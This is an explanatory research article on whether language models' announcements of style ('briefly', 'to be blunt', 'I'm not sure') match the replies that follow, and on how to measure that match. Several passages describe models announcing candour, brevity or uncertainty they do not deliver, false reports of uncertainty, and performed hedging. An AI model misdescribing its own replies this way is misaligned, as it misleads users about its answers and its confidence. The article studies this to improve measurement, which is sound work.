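# Do language models deliver the response style they announce?

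## What does it mean for a model to announce a style and deliver it?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often describe an answer before giving it. A reply may open with "in short", "I'll be blunt" or "I'm not certain, but". Linguists call this kind of comment on the text itself *metadiscourse*, and human writers often use it to help readers interpret what follows. The description may not fit the answer. If a reply opens with "I'm not certain" but then makes only flat assertions, the reader has to decide whether to believe the stated doubt or the confident wording.

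In an invented example, a user describes a plan to quit a salaried job and open a bakery, and asks whether it is a good idea. The model's reply begins, "I'll keep this short and give you my blunt verdict." It then continues for five paragraphs, taking about 400 words in all. The model praises the user's courage, then gives equal space to the attractions and risks of owning a small business. The fourth paragraph gives advice about savings and accountants, and the fifth concludes that the right choice depends on what the user values most.

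The model announced a short reply, a blunt tone and a verdict in its first sentence, but the rest of the reply has none of them. A reply can also deliver one of these without the others. For example, forty words ending in "it depends" would have been short without giving a verdict, while a reply that started with "No, not this year" would have given one even if it ran to 400 words. The five paragraphs may well be good advice, since many decisions deserve a balanced answer. They are a mismatch only because the first sentence announced something else.

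An *announcement* is a statement a model makes in its reply about the style of that reply. The model *delivers* that style if a judge who reads the rest of the reply, with the announcement removed, finds that it has the announced quality. The judge doesn't see the announcement because announcements tend to sound like the style they announce, as "I'll be blunt" does. *LLMbench* (2026) presents a tool for reading model outputs side by side. The tool highlights words by categories from the linguist Ken Hyland, including hedges ("might", "perhaps") and boosters ("clearly", "certainly"), and the paper treats a reply dense with hedges as cautious. Counting hedges across a whole reply would include the "perhaps" in an opening such as "perhaps I'm wrong", so the announcement would count as evidence of the caution it announces.

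### Four kinds of announcement

Announcements differ in what would make them true. A *forecast*, such as "this will be short", describes text that does not exist yet, and it is true if that text turns out to be short. What counts as short depends on the question, since sixty words is a long answer to a question about the capital of France but a short explanation of quantum mechanics. A judge could set a fixed word limit or compare the reply with what the same model writes when it makes no forecast, and these standards can give different results. If a model that usually writes 600 words writes 300 after "this will be short", it has halved its answer but may still exceed the word limit. The judge has to choose the standard before looking at the replies.

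A *self-description*, such as "to be blunt" or "in short", is hard to check because it's often unclear how much text it covers. In "To be blunt, the second chapter drags", the phrase may cover only its own clause, which is blunt. If six paragraphs of softened criticism follow, whether the model delivered the style depends on whether the phrase covered them too. Some self-descriptions are also *sincerity markers*, words such as "honestly" and "genuinely" that speakers use to assure others of their candour. These are even harder to check because they don't describe a visible quality of the text. For example, "Honestly, I like the plan" would be false if the model rated the same plan poorly when the user presented it as a stranger's, but a judge would need that second reply to find out.

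"I'm not sure" is a *report of a state*, and it calls for two separate checks. The first is whether the rest of the reply sounds unsure or asserts everything flatly. The second is whether the model is actually unsure. Suppose it writes "I'm not sure, but possibly 1887", and gives 1887 in every one of a hundred fresh attempts at the question. The reply is hesitant throughout, so the model has delivered the announced style, but the report looks false because the answer never changes.

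A *promise*, such as "I'll keep it brief from now on", extends the definition to later replies, which make it true or false. The promise itself may have little influence on those replies. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, followed by instructions from the developers who build applications and then those from users. The model's earlier messages rank last, under the label "No Authority". So if a user asks for brevity and the model agrees, the user's request still counts as an instruction later on, but a promise that the model volunteered does not. OpenAI also notes that ChatGPT truncates conversations that grow too long to process, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, so an old promise could drop out of the model's input. The company revised the *Model Spec* in August 2026, but the changes listed in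 its *Model Release Notes* concern other matters.

### How a model comes to write an announcement

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model takes in everything so far, including whatever it has already written of its reply, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. For a prompt *x* and a reply made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the probability of the whole reply is the product of these steps:

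*p*(*y*₁ … *y*ₙ | *x*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × *p*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₙ₋₁)

In the bakery reply, the model wrote "I'll keep this short" before giving any advice. Those words were a guess about text it had not yet generated. They then became part of the input, and the probability of every later token was conditioned on them. No step in the procedure compares the finished reply with its opening, so the announcement can affect the answer only through those probabilities.

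That influence can be large, at least in a related case. Many current models write out their working, called a *reasoning trace*, before the visible reply. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied these traces in three small models. Traces that start with "Okay" or "Alright" tend to be long, and those that start with "To" or "First" tend to be short. The researchers swapped only the first token of existing traces, kept the next 199 tokens and let the model continue. In the smallest model, on school mathematics problems, replacing a long-running opener with "To" cut the average remaining length from 1,461 tokens to 419. The reverse swap, to "Okay", raised it from 48 to 510, but in a larger model it rose only from 43 to 75. When the researchers blocked attention to the first token at the points most sensitive to it, the gap in length between "First" and "Okay" traces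 shrank by 51 to 96 percent.

So an opening can still affect length a couple of hundred tokens later. But "Okay" is only correlated with long traces and doesn't describe length, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model that writes "short" in a visible reply responds to the word's meaning.

A model may have settled part of its answer before it announces a style. A reasoning trace may already contain a draft when the visible reply begins. Even without a trace, *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that chat models largely settle the topic of an open-ended reply before writing its first token. When the researchers supplied an opening on a different topic, the model's predictions for the following tokens became less certain. They tested only topic, so length and bluntness may or may not be settled that early. The result also matters for studying announcements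 with a *forced opening*, an obvious method in which the experimenter writes the first words of the reply and the model continues. OpenAI allows a similar intervention by letting developers insert messages in the assistant's name that the model never generated. If a model reacts differently to an opening that conflicts with its plan, a forced "I'll be blunt" could have effects that a spontaneous one lacks.

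Where does the habit of announcing come from in the first place? Developers build these models in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it by people. Human writers who put down "to be blunt" usually go on to be blunt, so one would expect pretraining to tie the phrase to the manner. What comes out of this stage can continue any text and has no settled way of answering questions. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant. Developers typically start by having the model imitate example replies. Then comes *preference training*, which rewards replies that people, or other models, prefer in comparisons. Often the developers train a separate *reward model* to predict these preferences. It gives each reply a score *r*, and in the usual set-up the chance that a judge prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference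 between their scores:

*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

The developers then adjust the assistant so that the reward model scores its replies higher. Some methods skip the reward model and train directly on the compared pairs.

The score applies to the whole reply, so a judge who likes both a candid-sounding first line and a gentle answer can reward them together, and the formula does not measure whether the two agree. This could explain the bakery reply, but it has not been demonstrated. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews work by Juzek and Ward in which comparisons between models point to preference training as a plausible contributor to overused words in scientific prose. The exact mechanism is still unknown there too, and overusing "delve" is a different habit from announcing a style and failing to deliver it.

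### Requested, echoed and volunteered announcements

Some announcements repeat the user's request, as when someone types "be brutally honest" and the reply opens with "Brutally honest answer:". Others come from a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the company or developer running a service places before the conversation, and which the user often never sees. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the instructions for one of the company's Claude models as of 9 November, includes an instruction to keep replies "focused, brief, and concise". If that model begins a reply with "Briefly:", it may well be repeating an instruction that the user doesn't know about.

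System prompts can suppress announcements too. In the same document, Anthropic tells the model to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" because such words "come off as disingenuous", and it lists "honest caveat" among the stock phrases to drop. The programmer Simon Willison noticed in September that the rule was new for a sister model, Claude Fable 5.1. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) describes it as a response to a common complaint about Claude's style. The rule should make sincerity markers rarer, but there is little reason to expect more candid answers. Wu and colleagues point out that a list of banned words can change a text's wording without changing its judgements.

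*PersonaFactory* (2026) goes further in suppressing announcements. Its system prompt specifies the register, density, warmth and expressed certainty of a model's replies, among other things, and instructs the model never to mention the style. A model that complies delivers the style without announcing it. Such replies would be a useful baseline for testing whether announcing a quality adds anything to having it.

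Volunteered announcements, which neither the user nor a system prompt called for, reveal the most about the model's own habits but are the hardest to identify with confidence. Willison concluded that crucial portions of Claude's system prompt remain unpublished, so even a careful outsider cannot rule out that an announcement in the consumer app echoes the system prompt. Researchers have more control when they use the API, the interface for programmers, because the updates described on Anthropic's *System prompts* page do not apply there, but they then study the model in different conditions from those most users meet.

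A volunteered announcement may also have very little to do with the reply that contains it. Wu and colleagues define a verbal tic as a recurrent expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need", and their categories include stock openings that recur whatever the length or content of the task. If a model writes "the short answer is" before long and short answers alike, the phrase no longer indicates how long the answer will be. Some replies would then match it by chance, so a fair test has to compare how often answers are short with and without the phrase.

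### Two neighbouring questions

Delivering an announced style is different from *instruction following*, which is doing what the user asked. A model can do either without the other. If a user asks for a thorough explanation and the model writes "Briefly:" followed by a thousand careful words, it has followed the instruction but not delivered the style it announced. Anthropic allows Claude to decline a request for a one-word answer on a contested issue and explain why brevity would not be appropriate. If Claude opens with "this needs more than one word" and then gives a nuanced answer, it delivers what it announced without following the requested format.

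The scoring tools for instruction following are still useful here. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) grades replies to style requests as a full match, a partial match, no match or a refusal. The grade depends on the dominant register, so a reply can be a full match despite one stray sentence. If the bakery user had asked for bluntness, one blunt sentence followed by five balanced paragraphs could hardly count as a full match. To score delivery, a researcher would delete the model's announcement from the reply, then grade the rest against that announcement instead of the user's request.

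Another related debate is about whether written reasoning reflects the computation that produced an answer. A model might write out a derivation after settling on its answer by some other route, and nobody could tell from the derivation alone. Readers can check most style announcements directly, because "this will be short" and the text after it are both on the page. They can't check reports of a state in the same way, because "I'm not sure" concerns something beyond the wording of the reply. Reasoning traces need separate treatment. OpenAI hides them from users, though it may show a summary, and Wu and colleagues recommend annotating them apart from final answers, since a recurring opener in a trace is little evidence about the reply. If a model writes "keep it short" in a hidden trace and then produces 400 words, it has departed from a plan, but it announced nothing to the user, who never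 saw the plan.

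## How can the match between announcement and answer be measured?

Suppose a researcher samples 2,000 replies from a chatbot and finds that 400 announce brevity, with openings such as "briefly" or "I'll keep this short". The researcher set a limit of 80 words in advance and removes the announcements before counting words. Of the 400 replies, 240 stay within the limit, so the delivery rate is 60 percent. All figures in this example are invented.

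Seeing "briefly" barely helps a user predict a short answer, because 60 percent of replies with the announcement are short and so are 55 percent of those without it (880 of 1,600). The delivery rate alone therefore makes the announcement look more informative than it is. It can also make announcements look less informative than they are. If a long-winded model delivers on 10 percent of its announcements and only 1 percent of its other replies are short, most of its announcements are false, but a short answer is still ten times as likely after one.

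Neither figure shows whether writing "briefly" changes the answer. To test that, the researcher has to control the announcement by running the same prompts twice, starting every reply with an announcement of brevity in one run and preventing the model from making one in the other. In the example, 62 percent of replies are short when the announcement is forced, compared with 54 percent when it is blocked.

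| Question | Measure | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the announcement true? | *D*, the share of announced replies that are short | 240 / 400 = 60% |
| Is it informative? | *D* minus *B*, the share of unannounced replies that are short | 60% − 55% = 5 points |
| Does it change the answer? | Share short with the opening forced, minus share short with it blocked | 62% − 54% = 8 points |

An announcement can be informative without changing anything, if the length of the reply is in effect settled before the model writes the first word. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the length of a reply from a model's internal activations before the reply began. In five assistant models, the probes explained between 51 and 94 percent of the variation in length. Some of that variation was easy to predict, because the test prompts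 included odd bans (on commas, for example) that greatly shortened the replies. But if length is settled that early, blocking "briefly" would leave the answer just as short. An announcement can also change the length without being informative. If a model tends to write "briefly" when its answer would otherwise be long, the word could shorten answers by eight points and still not be informative, because its effect would cancel out that tendency.

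### Comparing replies to the same prompt

Even the five-point gap may come from the mix of questions. For example, half of the 2,000 replies might answer factual questions and half explain something, with the model announcing brevity in 300 of the 1,000 factual replies and 100 of the 1,000 explanations. If 64 percent of factual replies and 48 percent of explanations are short, whether or not the model announces brevity, the totals are the same as before, with 240 of 400 replies short after an announcement and 880 of 1,600 short without one. The gap then exists only because the model announces brevity more often on factual questions, which more often get short replies.

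To avoid this, the researcher samples each prompt many times, compares announced and unannounced replies to the same prompt, and averages the differences:

*L* = Σ (*a*ᵢ / *A*) × (*D*ᵢ − *B*ᵢ)

Here *a*ᵢ is the number of announced replies to prompt *i*, *A* is their total over all the prompts compared, and *D*ᵢ and *B*ᵢ are the shares of announced and unannounced replies to that prompt that are short. If every prompt in the example followed the rate for its type, *L* would be zero. The calculation leaves out prompts on which the model always or never makes the announcement, since they lack one of the two kinds of reply. For a habitual phrase, that could be most prompts. The essay *Models learn how value words are used not what they mean* complains that Claude habitually opens with "I have to be honest..." where honesty has nothing to do with the topic. That is one user's impression, but if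 an opener did appear on nearly every reply, the researcher would have to block it to get replies for comparison.

Work on *activation steering*, which pushes a model towards a style or topic by adding a vector to its internal state, has a similar problem. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) dropped every pairing of prompt and style in which the model already showed the style without steering, such as a formal tone in a summary of an academic paper. This is reasonable when each prompt gets one unsteered reply. With many replies per prompt, subtracting the baseline is better, because a prompt that produces short answers half the time is still informative.

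Sampling error is another reason to be cautious about the five-point gap. If all 2,000 replies were independent, the 95 percent interval around the pooled gap would run from about −0.4 to 10.4 points. They aren't independent, since replies to the same prompt resemble each other. With 20 replies to each of 100 prompts and a correlation of 0.3 between replies to the same prompt, the variance of the overall share of short replies grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 2,000 replies give about as much information as 300 independent ones. The interval should therefore be clustered by prompt. Liu and colleagues do the equivalent in their first-token study by resampling whole questions at random 10,000 times, keeping each question's traces together, and taking the interval from the spread of the results.

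### Finding announcements and cutting them out

The simplest way to detect announcements is to search for a list of phrases. *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (Miller, 2026) gives 82 search patterns for humanlike wording, including "let me explain" and "to put it simply". A list is fast and gives the same result every time. But Miller's list also contains "basically", which often announces nothing, and no list will catch "you may not enjoy reading this" as an announcement of bluntness. Missing an announcement harms the measurement because the reply is placed in the comparison group and the judge reads the announcement.

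A language model can recognise more varied wording if it has a clear coding rule. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses one to sort models' answers to questions about their own behaviour. Statements like "I will..." and "I tend to..." count as predictions even when the predicted words sound like something else, such as a refusal. For example, a model that says it will begin with "I cannot provide a response" is predicting its usual wording, not refusing. The same rule would separate "I'll be blunt" from "This plan will fail", which is blunt but announces no style. In that study, though, a reply that visibly performs the behaviour counts only as a performance. Coding announcements requires separate codes for announcing a style and using it, because "Bluntly, this plan will fail" does both.

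That sentence is also awkward to cut. Removing all of it deletes what may be the bluntest part of the reply, while removing only "Bluntly" keeps that part. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) shows how a cut can change more than intended. The researchers cut long training answers off at a sentence boundary, hoping to vary only their length. This kept the opening, which states a position, but removed the later questions and qualifications, so it reduced hedging as well as length. For announcements, the smallest possible cut is the safest default. Repeating the scoring with whole first sentences removed, from announced and unannounced replies alike, would show whether the result depends on this choice.

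### Scores for length, hedging, bluntness and criticism

The standard for a match has to be specific enough that two people would apply it the same way. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a model applying a vague criterion must settle on one interpretation, even where people could reasonably hold several. One remedy is to break a style into features that anyone can count. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) does this in steps, from an extroverted personality to high-energy language to "at least three exclamation marks". Exclamation marks are easy to count, but a reply could contain three without seeming extroverted.

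Length is the easiest feature to score automatically, provided that the researcher counts only the words the user sees. Wu and colleagues warn that reported token totals can mix hidden reasoning with the answer, and that applications may insert progress updates. Scores designed for exact word counts also need changing. The rubric in *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy* (2025) gives 10 points to a reply of exactly 35 words and fewer as the count gets further from 35, so replies of 20 and 50 words get the same mark. "This will be short" sets an upper limit, so only the longer reply should lose points. The study's separate accuracy score is worth copying, because a reply can be short by leaving out the answer.

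Researchers usually measure hedging by counting hedges and boosters from a list. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) ignores a listed term if a negation appears in the three words before it, so "not clearly" doesn't count as confidence. Longer replies tend to contain more hedges, so *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports hedges per 100 words. Its human advisers hedged about 40 percent more often than its models.

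Word counts can't distinguish a hedge that limits a claim from one that is there for show. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) tries to separate the two and finds performed hesitancy in model texts at twice the human rate. That ratio is tentative, because language models assigned the labels and there was no formal check against human coders. A performed hedge still counts as delivery in the narrow sense of matching the announced style, because the reply sounds unsure, but whether the model is unsure has to be checked separately.

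Bluntness has no comparable word list, and people disagree about what counts as blunt. *NeuroBridge* (2025), a tool meant to bridge communication differences between neurotypes, used a language model to write messages meant to sound blunt, but several participants found them neutral, factual or reasonable. Bluntness is also hard to separate from content. A gentle writer reviewing a terrible manuscript may have to write harsher things than a blunt writer reviewing a good one, and a judge who rates the text directly may confuse the two.

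*Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025) deals with this confusion when measuring how strongly research abstracts state their claims. Thirty model personas, some more boastful than others, write abstracts from the same methods and results. GPT-4o then picks the abstract with the stronger claims from each pair, and the same formula that reward models use turns these choices into a score for each persona. The researchers then compared each of 8,485 conference submissions with the thirty versions written from its own content, a total of 254,550 comparisons. A scale for bluntness could work the same way. Models would restate the reply's verdict in thirty versions, from very soft to very harsh, and the reply would count as blunt if it was judged blunter than, say, 20 of them.

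Criticism depends on both content and tone, and *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) scores them separately. Its judge compares 480 statistical analyses by language models with a correct interpretation that the models never saw. One flag marks a changed factual claim, and another marks a reply that reaches the right conclusion in overly positive or negative language, such as a celebratory write-up of a confounded result. To test whether a model is as critical as it announces, a researcher could plant known faults in a draft and apply both flags to the model's reply. Only the tone flag would mark a reply that lists every fault but calls the draft superb.

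All these qualities can also fade partway through a reply. The dominant-register rubric in *From Behavior to Mechanism* grades a reply that "starts styled but reverts" as a partial match. Many announcements probably fail this way. The researcher has to decide in advance whether a partial match counts as delivery, or report the rate both ways. The study also shows the value of a baseline. When the prompt asked for a particular style, each of its six models fully adopted it on at least 18 of 20 prompts, and without the request at most 5 of 20 replies had it. However, the models were following a user's request and had not announced a style.

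### How LLM judges fail

Researchers tend to use an LLM judge to measure anything beyond word counts. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists known biases, including preferences for answers in a certain position, longer answers, rich formatting and emotional language. Better models reduce these biases but don't remove them. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the order of two answers changed 32 percent of the smallest judge's verdicts and 12 to 15 percent for the MiniMax models, which were among the strongest. Not every judge has every bias, so it makes sense to test the particular judge being used. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026), for example, tested an LLM-based scoring system that gave no credit for meaningless padding and took marks off for duplicated text.

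An announcement might itself sway the judge, and the closest evidence comes from judges that look at images. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), researchers added a plausible explanation while keeping the image, question and answer the same. This shifted the judgements, about as much for ordinary explanations as for deliberate persuasion. "I'll be blunt" may sway a judge less, because it offers no evidence, while an explanation at least appears to. But the same paper cites work by Raina and colleagues in which phrases unrelated to the content raised scores regardless of the answer's quality. The effect of an announcement would be easy to test by giving a judge identical text with the announcement, without it, and with the opposite announcement ("I'll be gentle").

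Hiding the announcement doesn't help much if the judge can guess what the study expects. The judges in *From Behavior to Mechanism* received a note on what each test item was meant to measure. When the author repeated the judging with the same instructions, 96.3 percent of the labels stayed the same, but when he removed the note, only 86.6 percent did. The check covered judgements about values and reasoning, not style, but the same precaution applies to style. The judge should rate every reply for bluntness without knowing which ones the model had announced as blunt.

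Panels of judges are a partial remedy at best. The six models in that study agreed well on style (κ = 0.789, where κ is agreement corrected for chance and 1 is perfect). However, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that majority voting didn't reliably improve accuracy, because judges tend to make the same mistakes, even when they are from different model families. High agreement could therefore mean a shared error. Checking a sample against human labels is more reassuring. Fan and colleagues had three people label 600 outputs and got a κ of 0.83 between their judge and the humans, though many of their features, such as emojis or an explicit warning, are easier to spot than bluntness.

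The measured effect can also depend on whether the judge sees replies one at a time or side by side. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues banned common words and punctuation, a judge that scored replies one at a time recorded a 3.5 percent drop in quality. The same judge recorded a 23 percent drop in comprehensiveness when it saw the restricted and unrestricted replies side by side. The two figures measure slightly different things, so the format does not account for the whole gap. Still, side-by-side comparison seems better for detecting the effect of a forced opening. A delivery rate also needs a fixed standard, such as the scale of reference texts described above.

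### Forcing and blocking an opening

In the invented example, forcing the announcement made short answers eight points more common than blocking it. Before attributing this difference to the word "briefly", the researcher needs another run with a forced opening that announces nothing, such as "Here is my answer." If 61 percent of those replies were also short, seven of the eight points would have come from forcing any opening.

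The content of the opening sometimes matters. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gave models the first token of the correct answer to factual questions, and accuracy rose by 12.7 to 20.8 points across three tests. A generic opening, "Given the question, my answer is:", changed accuracy by less than one point, and a plausible but wrong first token didn't help. But the correct first token reveals part of the answer, which a word like "briefly" doesn't, so one can't assume that a style announcement has as large an effect.

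Instructing a model to skip any preamble can block the announcement, but it can also shorten the rest of the reply. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues gave the small model Qwen-2.5-7B such an instruction, which ruled out only openers such as "Certainly!", its average reply fell from 448 words to 113. In a study of brevity, a drop like that would make the blocked replies so short that announcing brevity would seem to lengthen answers. Discarding announced replies and sampling again doesn't work either, because it only reproduces the unannounced group. A better method is to leave the prompt unchanged and set the probability of the announcement's opening tokens to zero during generation. The model may still announce the style in other words, so the researcher should run the detector on the blocked replies too.

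A forced opening should also be a complete phrase. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) has one model continue an opener written by another. The paper instructs the continuing model to finish the opener if it is a fragment, to avoid restating it if it is a complete sentence, and to change course politely if it is unhelpful. Without such instructions, a model might spend its first sentence repairing the announcement. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that some models also detect that someone else has written part of their reply and drift back towards their usual answer. A weak effect of forcing may therefore understate the effect of an announcement that the model writes unprompted.

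### What a first word does to reasoning length

The best-developed experiment of this kind is the first-token study by Liu and colleagues. Before swapping the first tokens of existing reasoning traces, they ran three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 three times on each of 500 school mathematics problems, without controlling the first token. More than 90 percent of the traces began with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First", and those that began with "Okay" or "Alright" were much longer on average.

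That comparison pools all the problems, so its result might only reflect that the models write "Okay" when a problem is hard. The researchers therefore forced each of the four openers onto every problem and averaged the lengths within each problem before averaging across problems. The difference in length remained, and it also appeared in harder mathematics, programming and logic. Forcing an opener can't explain the difference, because every group in this comparison had a forced opener.

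To find out how one token could matter for so long, the researchers compared the model's predictions after the two openers, position by position, with the rest of the text held fixed. They measured the distance between the two sets of predictions, *p* and *q*, by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

*J* = ½ KL(*p* ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(*q* ‖ *m*), where *m* = (*p* + *q*) / 2

KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and *J* is zero when the opener makes no difference to the next token. *J* was close to zero at most positions, and the top tenth of positions accounted for 69 to 82 percent of the total. The researchers then kept "First" at the start of the trace but, at the sensitive positions, drew the next token from the predictions the model would have made after "Okay". The traces became 3.7 to 7.9 times as long. The reverse substitution shortened traces by 53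 to 90 percent. So the opener seems to affect length through a limited number of later points where the model could either stop or carry on.

The size of the effect depends on the task. When the researchers replaced an opener that tends to precede long traces with one that tends to precede short ones, the rest of the trace shrank by 15 to 42 percent on logic problems but by only 5 to 13 percent on programming problems. The effect of announcements probably varies in the same way, with "briefly" making little difference where the task determines how much there is to write.

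Reasoning length is only a partial analogue of answer style, though. The researchers excluded the final answer from their counts, so a long trace could have ended in a one-line answer. "Okay" also has no meaning related to length. Liu and colleagues suggest that models may learn which expressions tend to go with long reasoning. Such an association could link "briefly" to short answers regardless of the word's meaning, or equally to long answers if the model's training examples used the word loosely. Length is also the easiest aspect of style to measure, so the result offers little guidance about bluntness or candour.

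### Direct studies

No published study appears to have collected models' style announcements and scored the answers that follow. In their review of verbal habits, which runs to October 2026, Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements of the newest models, even for the habits people complain about most.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) comes closest to measuring this match. The researchers taught a model new words that each trigger a style, such as very short answers or flattery, and had it describe in plain language what each word meant. For the word that triggers short answers, the model described replies that are "exceptionally concise and direct". The researchers then gave the model these descriptions as instructions and tested whether it produced the same styles. This compares a model's description of a style with the style itself, as a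 study of announcements would also have to do. But here the model receives the description as an instruction in a new prompt, whereas an announcement is part of the reply it describes.

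## When a model says it will be brief, is the answer short?

Brevity is the best-measured quality of an answer, partly because engineers have a financial reason to predict length. A model could fulfill "I'll keep this short" by predicting how much it will write, or by tracking the length as it writes and stopping in time. Researchers have tested both abilities and have also searched the model's activations for length information that its stated predictions may leave out.

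### Short compared with what?

Models differ greatly in how much they usually write. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026), eight models wrote about the same 28 topics. With no length limit, Grok 4 averaged 181 words and Kimi K3 averaged 441. A 220-word reply would be brief for Kimi K3 but longer than usual for Grok 4.

Users rarely know how long a model's answers usually are, though, so they probably take "briefly" to mean brief for the question they asked. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) uses a baseline closer to that meaning. Its benchmark, YapBench, pairs each prompt with the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient for a typical user, and measures how much longer the model's reply is. It includes only prompts for which annotators broadly agree that a short answer is best, so the method would suit announcements of brevity on factual questions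 better than those on requests for advice, such as whether to quit a job to open a bakery.

In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) labelled the content of 500 replies from ten models, mostly to factual questions. The minimal answer took up about 42 percent of the text. The rest was mostly additional information (about 21 percent), irrelevant material (18 percent) and explanations (11.5 percent). Conversational additions such as "I hope that helps!" made up about 5 percent, and most of the small remainder was repetition.

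Cutting the pleasantries would therefore barely shorten a typical reply. To be brief, a model also has to leave out context and explanation that it would normally include and that some users want. The share of irrelevant material is probably a poor guide to current models, because the Phi-3 and Llama 3 families produced a lot of it. Phi-3-mini averaged more than 1,200 tokens on every dataset, while the reference answers averaged between 4 and 68, which looks more like a failure to stop than a wordy style. Poddar and colleagues also found that about 19 percent of replies didn't begin with the minimal answer, usually because conversational text came first, and an announcement of brevity can delay the answer in the same way.

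### Forecasts in words

Researchers were already asking chatbots to predict the length of their replies in 2023, mainly to save computing time. A server often processes several requests together, and in a simple setup the short replies have to wait for the longest one to finish. In *Response Length Perception and Sequence Scheduling*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2023) wanted to group requests that would get replies of similar length. Their "perception in advance" prompt told the model to print an estimated word count on the first line and then answer. They compared each estimate with the reply that followed it and with a separate reply to the original prompt, which didn't ask for an estimate.

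| Model | Average error, reply that follows the estimate | Average error, separate reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 22 words | 100 words |
| Claude | 37 words | 63 words |
| ChatGPT | 51 words | 89 words |
| Vicuna-13B | 94 words | 92 words |
| Vicuna-7B | 123 words | 122 words |

Zheng and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 and Claude adjusted their answers to fit the estimate, while the estimate barely affected the small Vicuna models' answers. But part of the gap probably arose because two replies to the same prompt differ in length anyway, so the separate reply would match the estimate less closely even if the estimate had no influence. The Vicuna results can't rule this out, because those models' estimates were so far off that a little extra variation would hardly show.

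These models are all long out of date, but the experiment illustrates how a model can make its forecast accurate by writing an answer to fit it. GPT-4 was much better at this than at predicting what it would otherwise have written, which it did poorly. It is uncertain whether "I'll keep this short" works the same way, because the phrase gives the model no number to aim at.

More recent models still forecast poorly on long tasks. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, how many tokens they would need to fix real software bugs. Although the models could inspect the code before estimating, the correlation between estimated and actual use never exceeded 0.39, and every model tended to underestimate. Token use is partly unpredictable, because a model's highest count across attempts at the same problem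 was typically about twice its lowest. A chat reply involves far fewer steps, so models may predict its length more accurately. But if they also underestimate the length of chat replies, they will be wrong more often when they announce a short answer than when they announce a long one.

### What the activations contain

A model's activations may hold better information about length than its words do. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM* on four base models, which had only been pretrained, and their chat versions. All eight were small even for 2025, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

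The researchers recorded the model's activations at the end of each prompt, before it had written anything. The model then wrote its reply, always choosing the most probable next token, and the researchers counted the reply's tokens. They trained a small neural network on 60 percent of the prompts to predict this count from the activations. They used another 20 percent to choose the best layer and network size, and tested the network on the final 20 percent.

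The predictions correlated strongly with the true lengths for the chat models, and more weakly but still positively for the base models. Probes trained on one collection of prompts also worked on another, though less accurately. The same method could predict other features of the reply, such as which animal would appear in a story. In further tests on chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, predictions were more accurate for the larger models within each family.

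Dong and colleagues then asked the chat models to estimate the length of their answer in tokens before giving it, and gave the base models worked examples with the lengths filled in. The base models' estimates had almost no rank correlation with the real lengths, and most chat models did only slightly better. Early experiments on introspection had found the same weakness. The probes predicted length far better than either group's estimates did. The researchers conclude that the models encode more about their coming replies than they can express in an explicit estimate.

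That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison favours the probes. They learned from many measured replies, while the chat models had only an instruction. The researchers also collected the estimates in a separate run and compared them with replies the models had written without estimating. This test would miss any adjustment a model made to its answer to match its estimate, as GPT-4 seems to have done. Zheng and colleagues found that models estimate words better than tokens, but using tokens here is less of a problem than it looks. A rank correlation ignores scale, so a model that always guessed half the true number would have scored perfectly.

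Engineers have since used activations to schedule requests. In *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a predictor whose estimates of Qwen2.5-7B's reply lengths were off by 103 tokens on average, compared with 302 for the 2023 self-estimation method. On long-text tasks, the server's padding ratio, a measure of the computation wasted on padding short replies, was 0.18 with this predictor and 0.51 with an earlier one that also used activations.

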